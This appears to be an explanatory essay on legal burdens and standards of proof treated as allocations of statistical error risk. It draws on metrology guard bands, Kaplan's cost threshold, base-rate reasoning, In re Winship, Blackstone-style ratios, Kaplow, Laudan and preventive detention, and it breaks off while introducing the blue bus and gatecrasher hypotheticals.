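# Legal burdens and standards of proof as allocations of statistical error risk

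## Two kinds of error and who carries them

A burden of proof is a legal rule about which side must establish a disputed fact, and a standard of proof is a rule about how strong the evidence must be. Courts apply these rules in every trial. Regulators apply similar rules, often under other names, when they license a medicine or enforce a pollution limit.

Burdens and standards of proof matter because decision-makers work with incomplete evidence. A judge or an inspector will sometimes act against a party who has done nothing wrong, and will sometimes let a harmful one through. Better evidence makes both mistakes rarer, but once the evidence is in, reducing one kind means accepting more of the other. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, describes the strictness of the burden as what divides error between wrongful liability and wrongful exoneration.

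Legal limits come in two broad forms. Under a prohibition regime, people may act until an authority proves that they broke a rule, as with speeding. Under a permission regime, they may not act until they prove that they meet a condition, as with a new drug. The same limit can take either form, and the choice shifts the harm caused by doubt about the facts from one group of people to another, by an amount that depends on the standard of proof.

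### One limit, three decision rules

The two errors are easiest to see where the limit is a number. Suppose a regulation caps dissolved mercury in industrial waste water at 10 nanograms per litre, and a laboratory measures a sample from a plant. The reading will differ somewhat from the true concentration, which nobody can observe. Measurement specialists express the likely size of this difference as a standard uncertainty, the standard deviation of the plausible true values around the reading. In this example it is 0.5 nanograms per litre.

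Producer's risk is the chance that the decision-maker rejects a compliant product or holds an innocent party liable. Consumer's risk is the chance that the decision-maker accepts a non-compliant product or clears a harmful party, so that the public bears the harm. The names come from factory inspection, where a manufacturer loses the sale of a good item or a buyer receives a bad one. They are less ambiguous than "false positive" and "false negative", because lawyers and economists usually call the conviction of an innocent person a false positive, whereas metrologists use the same term for the opposite error, accepting a bad item.

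The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, a body of eight international organisations, wrote JCGM 106, the standard guide to such decisions. The International Organization of Legal Metrology reissued it as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). The guide contains three decision rules for a reading near a limit.

Under simple acceptance, the inspector compares the reading with the limit and ignores the uncertainty at that step. A reading of 10 or less passes. The guide also calls this "shared risk", which fits because when the reading is right at the limit, the chance of a mistake is about 50% whichever way the inspector decides.

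The other two rules use a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the measured value at which the decision changes. For 95% confidence on one side of a limit, the margin is 1.64 standard uncertainties, or 0.82 in the example. Under guarded acceptance, the inspector puts the margin inside the limit and passes only readings of 9.18 or less. Under guarded rejection, the margin lies outside the limit, and the inspector acts only on readings above 10.82.

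A reading of 10.4 fails under simple acceptance and guarded acceptance but is not rejected under guarded rejection, even though the water, the instrument and the legal limit are the same in all three cases. The table also shows what would happen over many samples to a compliant plant with a true level of 9.8 and a non-compliant plant with a true level of 10.5. The percentages follow from a normal distribution of measurement error.

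| Decision rule | Rejects readings above | Reading of 10.4 | Compliant plant at 9.8 wrongly rejected | Violating plant at 10.5 wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 10.00 | rejected | 34% | 16% |
| Guarded acceptance | 9.18 | rejected | 89% | 0.4% |
| Guarded rejection | 10.82 | not rejected | 2% | 74% |

No row is good for both plants. Guarded acceptance nearly eliminates the consumer's risk, but a plant that runs at 9.8 would have to clean its water well below the legal limit to pass with any regularity, so in practice the limit is below 10. Guarded rejection has the reverse effect, and a plant could discharge at 10.5 for a long time before anyone acted.

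OIML notes that authorities often use guarded rejection when they want clear evidence of a breach before taking negative action, and gives speeding as the example. If a radar has a relative uncertainty of 2% and police require 99.9% certainty that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h, they should issue tickets only from about 107 km/h. This margin reflects a decision about producer's risk, although drivers, who know it well, tend to think of it as police tolerance.

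Statisticians describe the same choice in different terms. A null hypothesis is the claim that a test keeps unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. Under guarded rejection, the null hypothesis is that the water complies. The significance level, or alpha, is the highest long-run rate at which the test rejects a null hypothesis that is true. Here alpha is 5%, which is the rate for a plant that discharges at exactly 10. Cleaner plants face a smaller risk. Power is the chance that the test rejects the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true, so it depends on which alternative is chosen. The mercury test has a power of 26% if the true level is 10.5, 64% if it is 11 and 91% if it is 11.5.

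Guarded acceptance swaps the hypotheses. The null is now that the water exceeds the limit, the plant has to overturn it, and the 5% alpha caps the consumer's risk instead of the producer's. The equivalence tests that regulators apply to generic drugs have the same reversed form. So if an agency "tests at the 5% level", one has to know the null hypothesis to tell whom the 5% protects.

A better instrument reduces both risks. If the laboratory halves its uncertainty to 0.25, the guard band falls to 0.41 and the range of contestable readings is half as wide. Who has a reason to pay for the better instrument depends on the decision rule. Under guarded acceptance, the plant gains from measuring well because it can run closer to the limit. Under guarded rejection, the authority gains, while a plant that runs slightly over the limit does best with a noisy measurement.

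### Production, persuasion and the usual standards

A laboratory can leave a result undecided, an option that a trial court usually lacks. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from Britain's national accreditation body, allows rules with this third outcome. In one example, an inspector accepts an electronic component when the probability that it conforms is at least 95%, rejects it at 90% or below, and classes anything in between as "undetermined". A court that has heard a case has to give judgment for one side, and leaving the parties where they stand in effect decides for the defendant. The law therefore needs a rule for cases in which the evidence has not settled the matter.

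That rule is one of two that lawyers long called by the same name, "burden of proof". James Bradley Thayer separated them in 1890, and Stein (1996), in *Allocating the Burden of Proof in Sales Litigation*, restates his distinction. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for an issue to be considered at all, and a party who carries it and offers nothing loses on that issue. Only the burden of persuasion distributes the risk of error. It is the duty to convince the decision-maker to the required standard, and the party who carries it loses if doubt remains after both sides have presented their evidence.

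The separation matters in practice because a reason for placing one burden on a party may not justify placing the other there. The most common argument for placing a burden on a party is that it has the evidence. Jeremy Bentham thought that the burden should fall on the party "on whom it will sit lightest". On Thayer's view, better access to evidence is a good reason to give a party the burden of production but not the burden of persuasion, because that access no longer gives the party any advantage once it has laid its documents before the court.

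Stein wrote against Jody Kraus, a law professor who had revived the access argument in 1994 for disputes over whether delivered goods match the contract. Kraus hoped the burden of persuasion would give the party who held the goods an incentive to produce the evidence. Stein replied that it would not do so for the evidence that matters. A self-interested seller with a damaging inspection report is certain to lose if she produces it and only likely to lose if she withholds it, whichever side bears the burden. An honest seller needs no incentive, and may become more guarded about ambiguous evidence if every ambiguity counts against her.

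Stein seems to be right about litigation over a past event, where the evidence exists and the other side can often compel its disclosure. The argument is weaker where the evidence does not exist yet and only one side can create it. A company that need only produce some evidence can run a small, cheap study and stop. It will pay for a large study only if it would lose when the small one leaves doubt.

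The standard of proof sets how strongly the party with the burden of persuasion must prove its case. American law has three familiar standards. Preponderance of the evidence, the usual civil standard, requires that the claim be more likely true than not. Clear and convincing evidence is a stricter standard for certain higher-stakes civil matters, such as fraud or the removal of citizenship. Proof beyond reasonable doubt is the criminal standard. Preponderance translates directly into a probability above 50%, but putting numbers on the stricter standards is contentious. *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow 2013) uses 75% for clear and convincing evidence and 90% or 95% for reasonable doubt, as illustrative values. When the evidence is evenly balanced, a state called equipoise, only the burden of persuasion decides the outcome.

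### What threshold the costs imply

In 1968 the law professor John Kaplan proposed an explanation of why the standard of proof is 50% in one kind of case and 90% or more in another, and most later work either uses or attacks it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, a set of notes for a philosophy of law course, gives his starting point. A juror who aims at the truth can miss it in two ways, and may reasonably mind one of them more than the other.

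Let P be the probability, on all the evidence, that the party did what the other side alleges. Let D1 be the cost of a wrongful finding against that party and D2 the cost of a wrongful clearance. If the tribunal finds against the party, it errs with probability 1 − P, so the expected cost is (1 − P) × D1. If it clears the party, it errs with probability P, and the expected cost is P × D2. It should find against the party when that is the cheaper course:

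P × D2 > (1 − P) × D1

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in P gives

P > D1 / (D1 + D2)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which is the preponderance standard. If a wrongful finding is ten times as bad as a wrongful clearance, which is Blackstone's ratio, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Conversely, a 75% threshold implies that a wrongful finding is three times as bad as a wrongful clearance, and a 95% threshold implies that it is nineteen times as bad.

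The threshold for conviction depends only on the ratio of the harms from the two errors, so it stays the same if both harms double. High stakes therefore don't justify the criminal standard by themselves, though judges and textbooks often cite them in its defense. As Kaplow points out, high stakes also make it worse to acquit a dangerous offender. A defender of the criminal standard has to show that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

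The US Supreme Court justified the civil standard loosely in *Grogan v. Garner* (1991), saying that preponderance gives a "roughly equal allocation of the risk of error" between the parties. Kaplan's formula supports a different claim, that a 50% threshold minimises the total harm from errors when the two kinds are equally harmful. The errors may still fall very unevenly. If the evidence in each of a hundred lawsuits makes the claim 60% probable, and those probabilities are accurate, the plaintiffs win all hundred. About forty defendants lose wrongly, and no plaintiff does.

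When a decision concerns future conduct, the harms from the two kinds of error can differ so much that the right threshold is far from any courtroom standard. Kaplow compares the gain from stopping a harmful act with the loss from stopping a harmless one, and applies this test to licences, drug approvals and medical treatment. Suppose a lifesaving treatment does a sick patient a hundred times as much good as the harm it does a healthy one. Then the doctor should treat whenever the probability of illness exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. Likewise, it may be right to refuse a nuclear plant an operating licence because of a small probability of disaster. A flat 50% rule would be absurd in these cases, and Kaplow presumes and hopes that agencies do not follow one.

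The threshold can be very low. In an example from UKAS, a gold miner sorts ore by density and would rather carry away worthless rock than throw away gold, so he keeps any sample with at least a 0.5% chance of being gold. By Kaplan's formula, he acts as if throwing away gold were about 200 times as bad as keeping worthless rock.

One serious objection to the approach concerns who decides how much weight to give the harm from each kind of error. Kaplan thought that in a rational system these weights would vary with the crime and even with the particular defendant, but the MIT notes point out an inconsistency in his view of what jurors should know. He wants them to hear about mandatory minimum sentences because sentences bear on the harm of a wrongful conviction. Yet he approves of keeping a defendant's criminal record from them, although the record bears on the harm of a wrongful acquittal.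 Courts mostly avoid the difficulty by fixing one standard for a whole class of cases, which makes outcomes more predictable but means the formula is applied less exactly.

In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe concluded that advocates of mathematical methods in trials had greatly exaggerated how useful the methods were, and that even if they made verdicts more accurate, they would conflict too deeply with other values for general use. His objections apply mainly to giving jurors an equation. A legislature that picks a standard of proof for thousands of cases is choosing how many errors of one kind to accept in order to avoid an error of the other kind, whether or not it calculates the number.

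Kaplow objects in both articles that the formula takes the stream of cases as given. Liability rules also affect what people do before any case arises. A lower threshold deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones, because people avoid useful activities that might land them in court by mistake. Once these effects count, the best threshold for judging past conduct need not match any fixed probability of guilt. In plausible settings, a stricter standard can even lead to more wrongful convictions, because it changes how people behave and so how many of them are exposed to a mistaken verdict. Kaplan's rule is therefore best justified where the decision only governs what happens next, as in licensing, though it is a useful first approximation for trials.

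### Why a 5% test is not 95% proof

Many readers mistakenly assume that a violation detected "at the 5% level" is 95% certain. This error matters whenever an agency or a court relies on a statistical test.

Suppose an authority tests 1,000 firms, of which 50 violate a rule, using a test with an alpha of 5% and a power of 80%. The test will flag 40 of the 50 violators and 5% of the 950 innocent firms, or about 48. Only 40 of the roughly 88 flagged firms are violators, so on this evidence alone, the probability that a flagged firm violated the rule is about 46%. A tribunal that found against every flagged firm would fall short of even the preponderance standard, which requires a probability above 50%, although the test met the conventional 5% significance threshold.

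Alpha is the share of compliant firms that the test flags, whereas a standard of proof concerns the share of accused firms that are guilty. Converting one to the other requires the base rate, which is the share of cases before the decision-maker in which the violation is real. The base rate here is 5%.

Kaplow gives a compact way to do the calculation using the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the evidence if the party is guilty divided by its chance if the party is innocent. The ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours guilt. For a flag from this test, it is 0.80/0.05, or 16. This falls short of the preponderance standard, which requires a ratio greater than the initial odds of innocence, 950 to 50, or 19. A 75% standard would require a ratio greater than three times 19, or 57, and a 90% standard more than nine times 19, or 171.

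If the authority tested only firms with a record of complaints, and a fifth of those were violators, the same test would flag 160 guilty and 40 innocent firms in every thousand. A flagged firm would then have an 80% probability of guilt, though neither alpha nor power had changed. Repeating the test on flagged firms also raises this probability. In the original group, with its 50 violators, about 32 violators and 2 or 3 innocent firms would fail both tests if the tests' errors were independent. The probability of guilt would then be about 93%, but 18 of the 50 violators would be missed. Residue laboratories also use two steps when they screen livestock for the banned steroid nandrolone. They treat a sample with a high first reading as suspect, then run a confirmation procedure.

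Inspectors of manufactured goods can make the same mistake. In an example from an OIML guide, a machine makes precision resistors, of which 90 in 100 meet the specification. Using guarded acceptance, the maker rejects 16 of every 100 resistors produced, including 7 good ones. The guide therefore puts the producer's risk at 7%, although the share of good resistors rejected is nearly 8%. Someone might infer from the 7% figure that a rejected resistor is 93% certain to be faulty, but 7 of the 16 rejected resistors are good, so the probability is only 56%.

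Even specialists make this mistake. A later example in the same guide gives a producer's risk of 7.5% for ball bearings and says this means that about 75 of every 1,000 bearings that fail inspection are really good. By the guide's own definition, it means that 75 of every 1,000 bearings inspected are good but fail. About 4.2% of the bearings are defective and the inspection catches nearly all of these, so good bearings make up roughly 65% of those that fail.

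A tribunal that uses base rates may count them twice, as the law professor Vaughn Ball warned in 1961 and Stein repeats. If a jury finds the evidence evenly balanced, the law could break the tie in favor of the kind of claim that is usually true, but the jurors have probably already weighed that background knowledge. The warning does not apply to a bare test result, which does not yet include a base rate. Someone has to supply one before drawing any conclusion from the result about the firm in question.

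### When it matters who must persuade

At a 50% standard, it hardly matters who carries the burden of persuasion. A plaintiff wins if her claim is 51% likely to be true and loses if it is 49% likely, whether she must show that it is more likely true than not or the defendant must show that it is more likely false than not. The two rules differ only when the probability is exactly 50%.

Stein gives three reasons for letting the defendant win those ties: enforcing a judgment for the plaintiff costs money, easier recovery would attract more weak claims, and people generally feel having something taken from them more keenly than failing to receive it. These reasons are modest, but they are offered to settle a small question. The question matters somewhat more if one doubts that judges can tell 48% from 52%, because a judge who cannot say which side is right may treat a whole band of cases as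 tied.

Under a 90% standard of proof, who bears the burden decides every case in which the probability of a violation is between 10% and 90%. If an authority must prove the violation, it can act only when that probability is above 90%. If the firm must prove its compliance, the authority can act unless that probability is below 10%. The range of cases decided by the burden is 25% to 75% under a 75% standard and 5% to 95% under a 95% standard.

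The mercury readings show the same pattern. If nothing was known about the plant beforehand, a reading of 9.18 means a 5% probability that the water exceeds the limit, and a reading of 10.82 means a 95% probability. Guarded acceptance and guarded rejection lead to different decisions only for readings between these two values. They apply the same 95% standard and differ only in which side has to meet it.

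Under Kaplan's formula, an authority that must reach 90% certainty before it acts behaves as if a wrongful finding were nine times as bad as a wrongful clearance. If the burden moves to the firm and the standard stays at 90%, the authority must behave as if a wrongful clearance were nine times as bad as a wrongful finding. The implied weight of one error relative to the other changes by a factor of 81. At a 50% standard, moving the burden would leave it unchanged. A legislature that wants to turn a prohibition into a permission without such a large change has to lower the standard at the same time.

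## Criminal conviction: proof beyond reasonable doubt

Criminal law is the clearest example of a prohibition regime. In common-law countries, the prosecutor has to prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt. The rule is meant to keep the producer's risk, here the risk of convicting an innocent person, very low. The public bears the consumer's risk that a guilty person goes free. The standard dates from the eighteenth century, but the US Supreme Court first explicitly held in 1970 that the Constitution requires it.

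### *In re Winship*

In 1967 a judge of the New York Family Court found that a 12-year-old boy had entered a locker and taken $112 from a woman's purse. New York law required the judge to decide by a preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary civil standard. The boy's lawyer objected that the proof did not go beyond reasonable doubt. The judge agreed, but answered: "Our statute says a preponderance, and a preponderance it is." The boy went to a training school for 18 months, with possible extensions until he turned 18, for a total of up to six years. New York's highest court upheld the decision by four votes to three.

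The Supreme Court reversed the New York decision in *In re Winship*. Writing for the majority, Justice William Brennan held that the prosecution must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and that a child who faces confinement for a crime has the same protection. He reasoned that a convicted defendant may lose his liberty and is certain to suffer stigma, and that the public will not respect criminal law if it doubts whether the people courts condemn are guilty. New York's judges had called the difference between proof beyond reasonable doubt and a preponderance of the evidence "tenuous". Brennan replied that the trial judge had found the boy guilty by a preponderance while conceding that he might not have done so beyond reasonable doubt.

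Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed. He argued that because the standard of proof affects how often courts make each kind of error, the choice of standard should reflect how bad society thinks each error is. He considered the two errors about equally bad in a private lawsuit over money, but wrote that in a criminal case it is far worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. Harlan cited Kaplan's 1968 article, and his reasoning is Kaplan's formula for weighing the two errors, put into words.

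Three justices dissented in *Winship*. Chief Justice Warren Burger, joined by Justice Potter Stewart, feared that more formality would ruin the juvenile courts. Justice Hugo Black objected that the Constitution lists specific rights for criminal defendants, including counsel, indictment and a jury, but never mentions reasonable doubt. He would have let each legislature choose its own balance between convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. Since the ruling, American legislatures cannot set a standard lower than reasonable doubt for the elements of a crime.

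### A ratio but no number

How high the standard should be depends on how much worse a false conviction is than a false acquittal, and Harlan gave no figure. The most famous figure comes from William Blackstone, who wrote in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1769) that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Voltaire said two, Matthew Hale five, John Fortescue twenty and Benjamin Franklin a hundred. If these ratios measure the relative harm of the two errors, they imply thresholds of 67% for Voltaire, 83% for Hale, 91% for Blackstone, 95% for Fortescue and 99% for Franklin.

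Judges like to quote Blackstone's maxim but will not include it in jury instructions. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019) cites an Indiana decision of 1887 that allowed a trial judge to keep the maxim from the jury. Several federal appeals courts discourage trial judges from defining reasonable doubt. Some judges who do define it describe a doubt that would make a person "hesitate to act" in important private affairs. Others ask whether the jurors are "firmly convinced", the wording Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg preferred in 1994. A juror who thinks the defendant is 85% likely to be guilty cannot tell from either phrase whether to convict.

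According to DeKay's *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996), the Supreme Court has never committed to a ratio either. It came closest in 1978, when it called the ten-to-one weighting in a study of jury size "perhaps not an unreasonable assumption".

Judges disagree widely when asked what probability of guilt proof beyond reasonable doubt requires. In a survey that C.M.A. McCauliff published in 1982, the average answer was about 90%. Pi and colleagues list answers from 127 judges in the survey: 21 said 100%, 31 said 95%, 56 said 90%, 14 said 80%, one said 50%, and four gave other figures between 92% and 97%. No prosecutor can provide the certainty that the 21 judges who answered 100% would require. Even the difference between 80% and 95% is large, because an 80% threshold treats a wrongful conviction as four times as bad as a wrongful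 acquittal, while a 95% threshold treats it as nineteen times as bad.

Pi and colleagues want courts to give jurors the standard of proof as a number. Their best evidence is an experiment by Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton, who gave mock jurors the same facts with different instructions and counted verdicts for the plaintiff or prosecution.

| Standard | Verdicts against the defendant, instruction in words | Verdicts against the defendant, instruction in numbers |
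|---|---|---|
| Preponderance | 31% | 66% |
| Clear and convincing | 38% | 52% |
| Reasonable doubt | 43% | 31% |

Mock jurors who received the usual verbal definitions did not respond significantly to the standard of proof, and any differences in their verdicts were the opposite of what the law intends. Jurors who received numerical definitions responded as the law intends, but this improvement disappeared when the experimenters combined the numbers with the words. If real jurors behave the same way, "beyond reasonable doubt" gives an accused person little more protection than a defendant has in a contract dispute. However, the mock jurors' verdicts had no real consequences, and the experiments tested too few wordings to show that no verbal definition could work.

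Any official number would also need a fuller account of what verdicts are worth. Kaplan's formula counts only the errors. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, sets out Tribe's version, which counts correct verdicts too. Let A be the value of acquitting an innocent person minus the value of convicting one, and let B be the value of convicting a guilty person minus the value of acquitting one. The court should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds

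A / (A + B)

The law professor Erik Lillquist, for instance, gave a correct acquittal a value of 0, a correct conviction 1, a wrongful acquittal −1 and a wrongful conviction −10. Then A is 10, B is 2 and the threshold is 83%, even though a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Larry Laudan and Harry Saunders compared published proposals that all kept Blackstone's ten to one but valued correct verdicts differently. The thresholds ran from 55% to 95%, so a court that adopted Blackstone's ratio would still have to decide how to value correct verdicts before it could set a threshold.

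### Why 91% certainty does not give ten to one

Blackstone's maxim may describe how bad each kind of error is, or how many of each a good legal system would make. DeKay showed that a standard of proof doesn't let us predict the ratio of errors. A court can follow a 91% rule faithfully and end up with any ratio, including more wrongful convictions than wrongful acquittals. Judge Jack Weinstein wrote in *United States v. Fatico* (1978) that a 95% standard means we would rather free twenty guilty people than convict more than one innocent person, and a reader could easily mistake that for a forecast of the errors such a standard will produce.

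Suppose investigators find strong evidence against 90% of guilty defendants and 5% of innocent ones, and the court convicts whenever they do. The first two rows of the table show this court's results for different sets of defendants. In the third row, better investigators find strong evidence against 99% of guilty defendants.

| Defendants | Guilty with strong evidence against them | Probability of guilt given strong evidence | Guilty acquitted | Innocent convicted | Ratio |
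|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 guilty, 100 innocent | 90% | 99% | 90 | 5 | 18 to 1 |
| 500 guilty, 500 innocent | 90% | 95% | 50 | 25 | 2 to 1 |
| 500 guilty, 500 innocent | 99% | 95% | 5 | 25 | 1 to 5 |

Each conviction in the table meets the 91% standard. Each acquittal is also correct under that standard, because without strong evidence the probability of guilt stays below 50%. The ratios differ because they depend on the base rate of guilt and the quality of the evidence, which the standard of proof does not control.

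The third row is the strongest argument against a target ratio. Better investigation cuts total errors from 75 to 30 without convicting any more innocent people, yet the court looks far worse by Blackstone's ratio. To get back to ten to one, it would have to start acquitting people it had good reason to think guilty. DeKay concluded that it is a mistake to aim for a particular error ratio, but that this criticism does not undermine probability thresholds. He also defended Harlan against commentators who thought Harlan had promised a ratio. Harlan claimed only that lowering the standard reduces wrongful acquittals relative to wrongful convictions, which is true for a given set of defendants and evidence.

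### When the standard changes who comes to court

Kaplow rejects the assumption that the set of defendants is fixed. He judges a standard of proof by what people do when they know it applies to them, and in his model they weigh the benefit of an act against the expected penalty. The expected penalty is the chance of coming to the authorities' attention, times the chance of being found liable, times the sanction. A lower standard of proof raises the expected penalty both for people planning harmful acts and for those planning harmless acts that might look bad in court. Kaplow calls the resulting loss of harmless activity "chilling".

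On Kaplow's view, the best standard therefore depends on how many people considering harmful acts, and how many considering useful ones, are close to changing their minds, and on how much harm or benefit those acts would bring. The law should demand very strong evidence when the harm is small and hard to deter and much useful conduct resembles it, but accept weaker evidence when the harm is extreme and easy to deter and almost nothing innocent resembles it. Few harmless activities look like burglary, whereas useful collaboration between companies can look like an antitrust violation, so a single standard for all crimes is unlikely to be right. Kaplow admits that these quantities are difficult to measure.

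The share of convictions that are wrongful can be a badly misleading measure of how well courts perform when the way they decide cases affects how many people commit crimes. A country that deterred every crime but occasionally convicted an innocent person would have only wrongful convictions, while a country where everyone offended and the courts convicted at random would have no wrongful ones.

A stricter standard can increase the number of wrongful convictions in two ways. When the authorities find suspects through patrols or audits, a stricter standard makes harmless conduct less legally risky, so more people engage in it and the authorities mistakenly take more of them to court. When the police start with a crime and look for the culprit, a stricter standard weakens deterrence, so there are more crimes to investigate and more chances to charge the wrong person.

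Suppose that 1,000 burglaries a year lead the police to charge 100 innocent people, and the courts convict ten of them. A stricter standard reduces this error rate from 10% to 8% but also weakens deterrence, and burglaries rise to 1,500. If the police make mistakes at the same rate, they now charge 150 innocent people and the courts convict twelve. When the error rate falls by a fifth, as it does here, wrongful convictions increase only if crime rises by more than a quarter. If the error rate halved, crime would have to more than double. Kaplow claims only that the effect is plausible in some settings, and it seems unlikely when accuracy improves greatly.

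A defender of *Winship* can accept all of this and deny that it matters. On this view, the state owes the standard to the person on trial and, as with the right to a lawyer, should not treat it as a tool for managing the crime rate. Tribe made this argument in 1971, long before Kaplow wrote, in a passage that Pi and colleagues quote. He argued that by insisting on the greatest certainty that seems reasonably attainable, the law affirms "the dignity of the accused" and refuses "to sacrifice him to the interests of others". A court that convicted a man on thin evidence to deter burglars would be exposing him to a greater risk of injustice for other people's benefit, which would be wrong even if fewer innocent people went to prison overall.

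The disagreement is about whether the extra innocent people in the burglary example have the same claim as the defendant now on trial. Under Kaplow's approach, they all count equally. Tribe's supporters would say that each of the extra people had a trial in which the court took every reasonable precaution, and that a court can owe no one more than that.

Tribe's argument supports a high standard but does not easily establish how high. Taken alone, it favors requiring certainty, which the law has not done for centuries. On the usual account, which some historians dispute, early English jurors feared damnation if they convicted wrongly, so they acquitted on any doubt at all. Pi and colleagues note that "reasonable doubt" entered the law in the late eighteenth century to make convictions easier. The standard therefore already reflects some weighing of the harm of freeing guilty people.

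### A lower standard for repeat offenders

The philosopher Larry Laudan thought the present standard frees far too many guilty people. He accepted Harlan's premise that a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal, but pointed out that any standard well above 50% is consistent with it. In *Different Strokes for Different Folks* (2018), Laudan proposed keeping reasonable doubt for first-time offenders and trying repeat offenders under the clear and convincing standard.

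Laudan measured harm in crimes. Violent offenders who left prison went on to commit an average of 1.2 known serious felonies over three years, roughly the time they would have served if convicted again. He used this figure as the harm of wrongly acquitting a repeat offender. For a first-time offender he used a third of it, 0.4, because studies by the US Sentencing Commission and others found reoffending rates about a third as high. He put the harm of a wrongful conviction at 2.2 in both cases, counting 1 for the harm to the innocent prisoner and 1.2 for the crimes of the real culprit, who remains free. With these values, Kaplan's formula gives a conviction threshold of 65% for repeat offenders and 85% for first-time offenders.

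Both parts of the 2.2 are doubtful. The 1.2 is for the real culprit remaining free, but he also remains free if the jury acquits the innocent defendant, unless the police reopen the case and catch him. If they never do, the 1.2 should be removed, and the threshold for repeat offenders falls to 45%, below the civil standard. The remaining 1 is doubtful because Laudan counts an innocent person's years in prison as no worse than one felony. If they are as bad as ten, the threshold rises to 90% and the case for a separate standard for repeat offenders disappears.

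Laudan's estimates of error rates are also weak. His figure for wrongful convictions, about 3% of all convictions, is an assumption. For wrongful acquittals he relies partly on Scotland, where juries could choose between "not guilty" and "not proven". About 15% of acquittals were "not proven", and he takes these defendants to be probably guilty. But a juror might choose "not proven" on much weaker suspicion. A share of acquittals also can't be compared with a share of convictions unless we know the number of each.

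Laudan answers the charge of unfairness by noting that courts already give repeat offenders longer sentences. But courts impose those sentences only after the prosecutor has proved guilt, whereas a lower standard of proof would apply while guilt is still in question. With a threshold of 65%, about 35 in every 100 defendants convicted on evidence that barely met the threshold would be innocent. Jurors who heard the special instruction would also learn that the defendant had a criminal record, which courts often keep from them for fear of prejudice.

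### Detention for crimes not yet committed

Some legal systems go further and detain people because they are likely to commit a crime. A cost formula seems better suited to such detention, since its purpose is to prevent harm. Jellema tested the formula on an imaginary law that lets a court send repeat violent offenders to a treatment facility for up to two years.

The first difficulty is whose valuation of the errors to use. In a study of physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals, the typical former patient thought one unnecessary use as bad as 141 failures to use restraints when needed, while the typical psychiatrist thought one such failure as bad as seven unnecessary uses. By Kaplan's formula, the threshold for using restraints would be above 99% on the patients' valuation and 12.5% on the psychiatrists'. Jellema concludes that there is no social consensus for surveys to discover.

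He proposes instead to choose plausible values, see what threshold they imply, and revise them if the result is unacceptable, a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium. He first treated a violent crime by someone left at liberty as ten times as bad as the needless detention of a harmless person. This gave a threshold of about 10%, which he judged far too low. He then reconsidered how bad two years of needless detention are and rated them 0.7 times as bad as the crime, which raised the threshold to about 52%.

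This makes the assumptions visible, so critics can challenge each one. The judgment about what threshold is acceptable also largely determines the result, and someone who found 80% more reasonable could adjust the values until the formula produced it. Under the low first result, the authorities could detain anyone with a 10% chance of offending, so a person would keep his liberty only if he were more than 90% likely to stay harmless. That is close to requiring permission to be free, even if the state formally carries the burden of persuasion.

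The people who build risk assessment tools may decide which kind of error is worse before a judge sees the case. The developers of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, for example, set it to favour overestimating risk because they regarded underestimating it as the worse mistake. Jellema notes that experts often report only a label such as "high risk", and that courts almost always intervene in those cases.

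Some civil commitment laws appear to restore the protection of *Winship* by requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt that a person is likely to do serious harm. The law professor Christopher Slobogin calls this a possible "sleight of hand", because the state must prove the risk beyond reasonable doubt, but the risk itself may be modest. For example, a judge could be sure beyond reasonable doubt that a man belongs to a group in which just over half will offend. If courts detained everyone in that group, nearly half of those detained would have harmed nobody.

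## Civil liability: the bus cases and purely statistical evidence

American courts have generally refused to hold anyone liable on a statistic alone, even though a sound statistic should sometimes be enough if the preponderance standard in civil cases means a probability above 50%. The standard example is a Massachusetts case about a driver who could not say whose bus had forced her off course.

### *Smith v. Rapid Transit*

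At about one in the morning on 6 February 1941, a woman named Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop when a bus came toward her at about forty miles an hour. She swerved to the right and hit a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair".

Smith sued Rapid Transit, which held the only franchise for a bus line on Main Street. A second line ran in Winthrop, but on other streets. Rapid Transit's timetable scheduled a bus to leave Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 for a thirty-minute trip along Main Street. Smith was driving toward the Highlands, so that bus would have been coming the other way at about the time of the accident.

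The trial judge directed a verdict for the company, and the state's highest court agreed. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945), Justice Spalding wrote that the ownership of the bus was "a matter of conjecture", because the franchise did not stop private or chartered buses from using the street. At most, the mathematical chances somewhat favoured Smith's claim, and he held that this was not enough because a preponderance required "actual belief" in the mind of the tribunal. Smith therefore had not met even the burden of production, so no jury weighed her evidence.

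Nobody in the case had counted the chartered buses on Main Street or estimated the probability that the bus was Rapid Transit's, which might have been 60% or 95%. One can read the decision as a ruling that Smith's evidence was weak, rather than a ruling on statistical evidence in general.

### The blue bus and the gatecrashers

The law professors Laurence Tribe and Charles Nesson turned Smith's case into a hypothetical. In the version used in Cheng's *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (2013), a driver swerves off a dark country road to avoid a bus and notices only that it is blue. The Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the blue buses in town. Both sides accept these facts and offer no other evidence. Lawyers call this naked statistical evidence because it describes a group and includes nothing about the particular event.

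The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published a second example in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but the organisers sold only 499 tickets, for cash and without receipts. The organisers sue a spectator picked at random. The probability that he is a gatecrasher is 50.1%.

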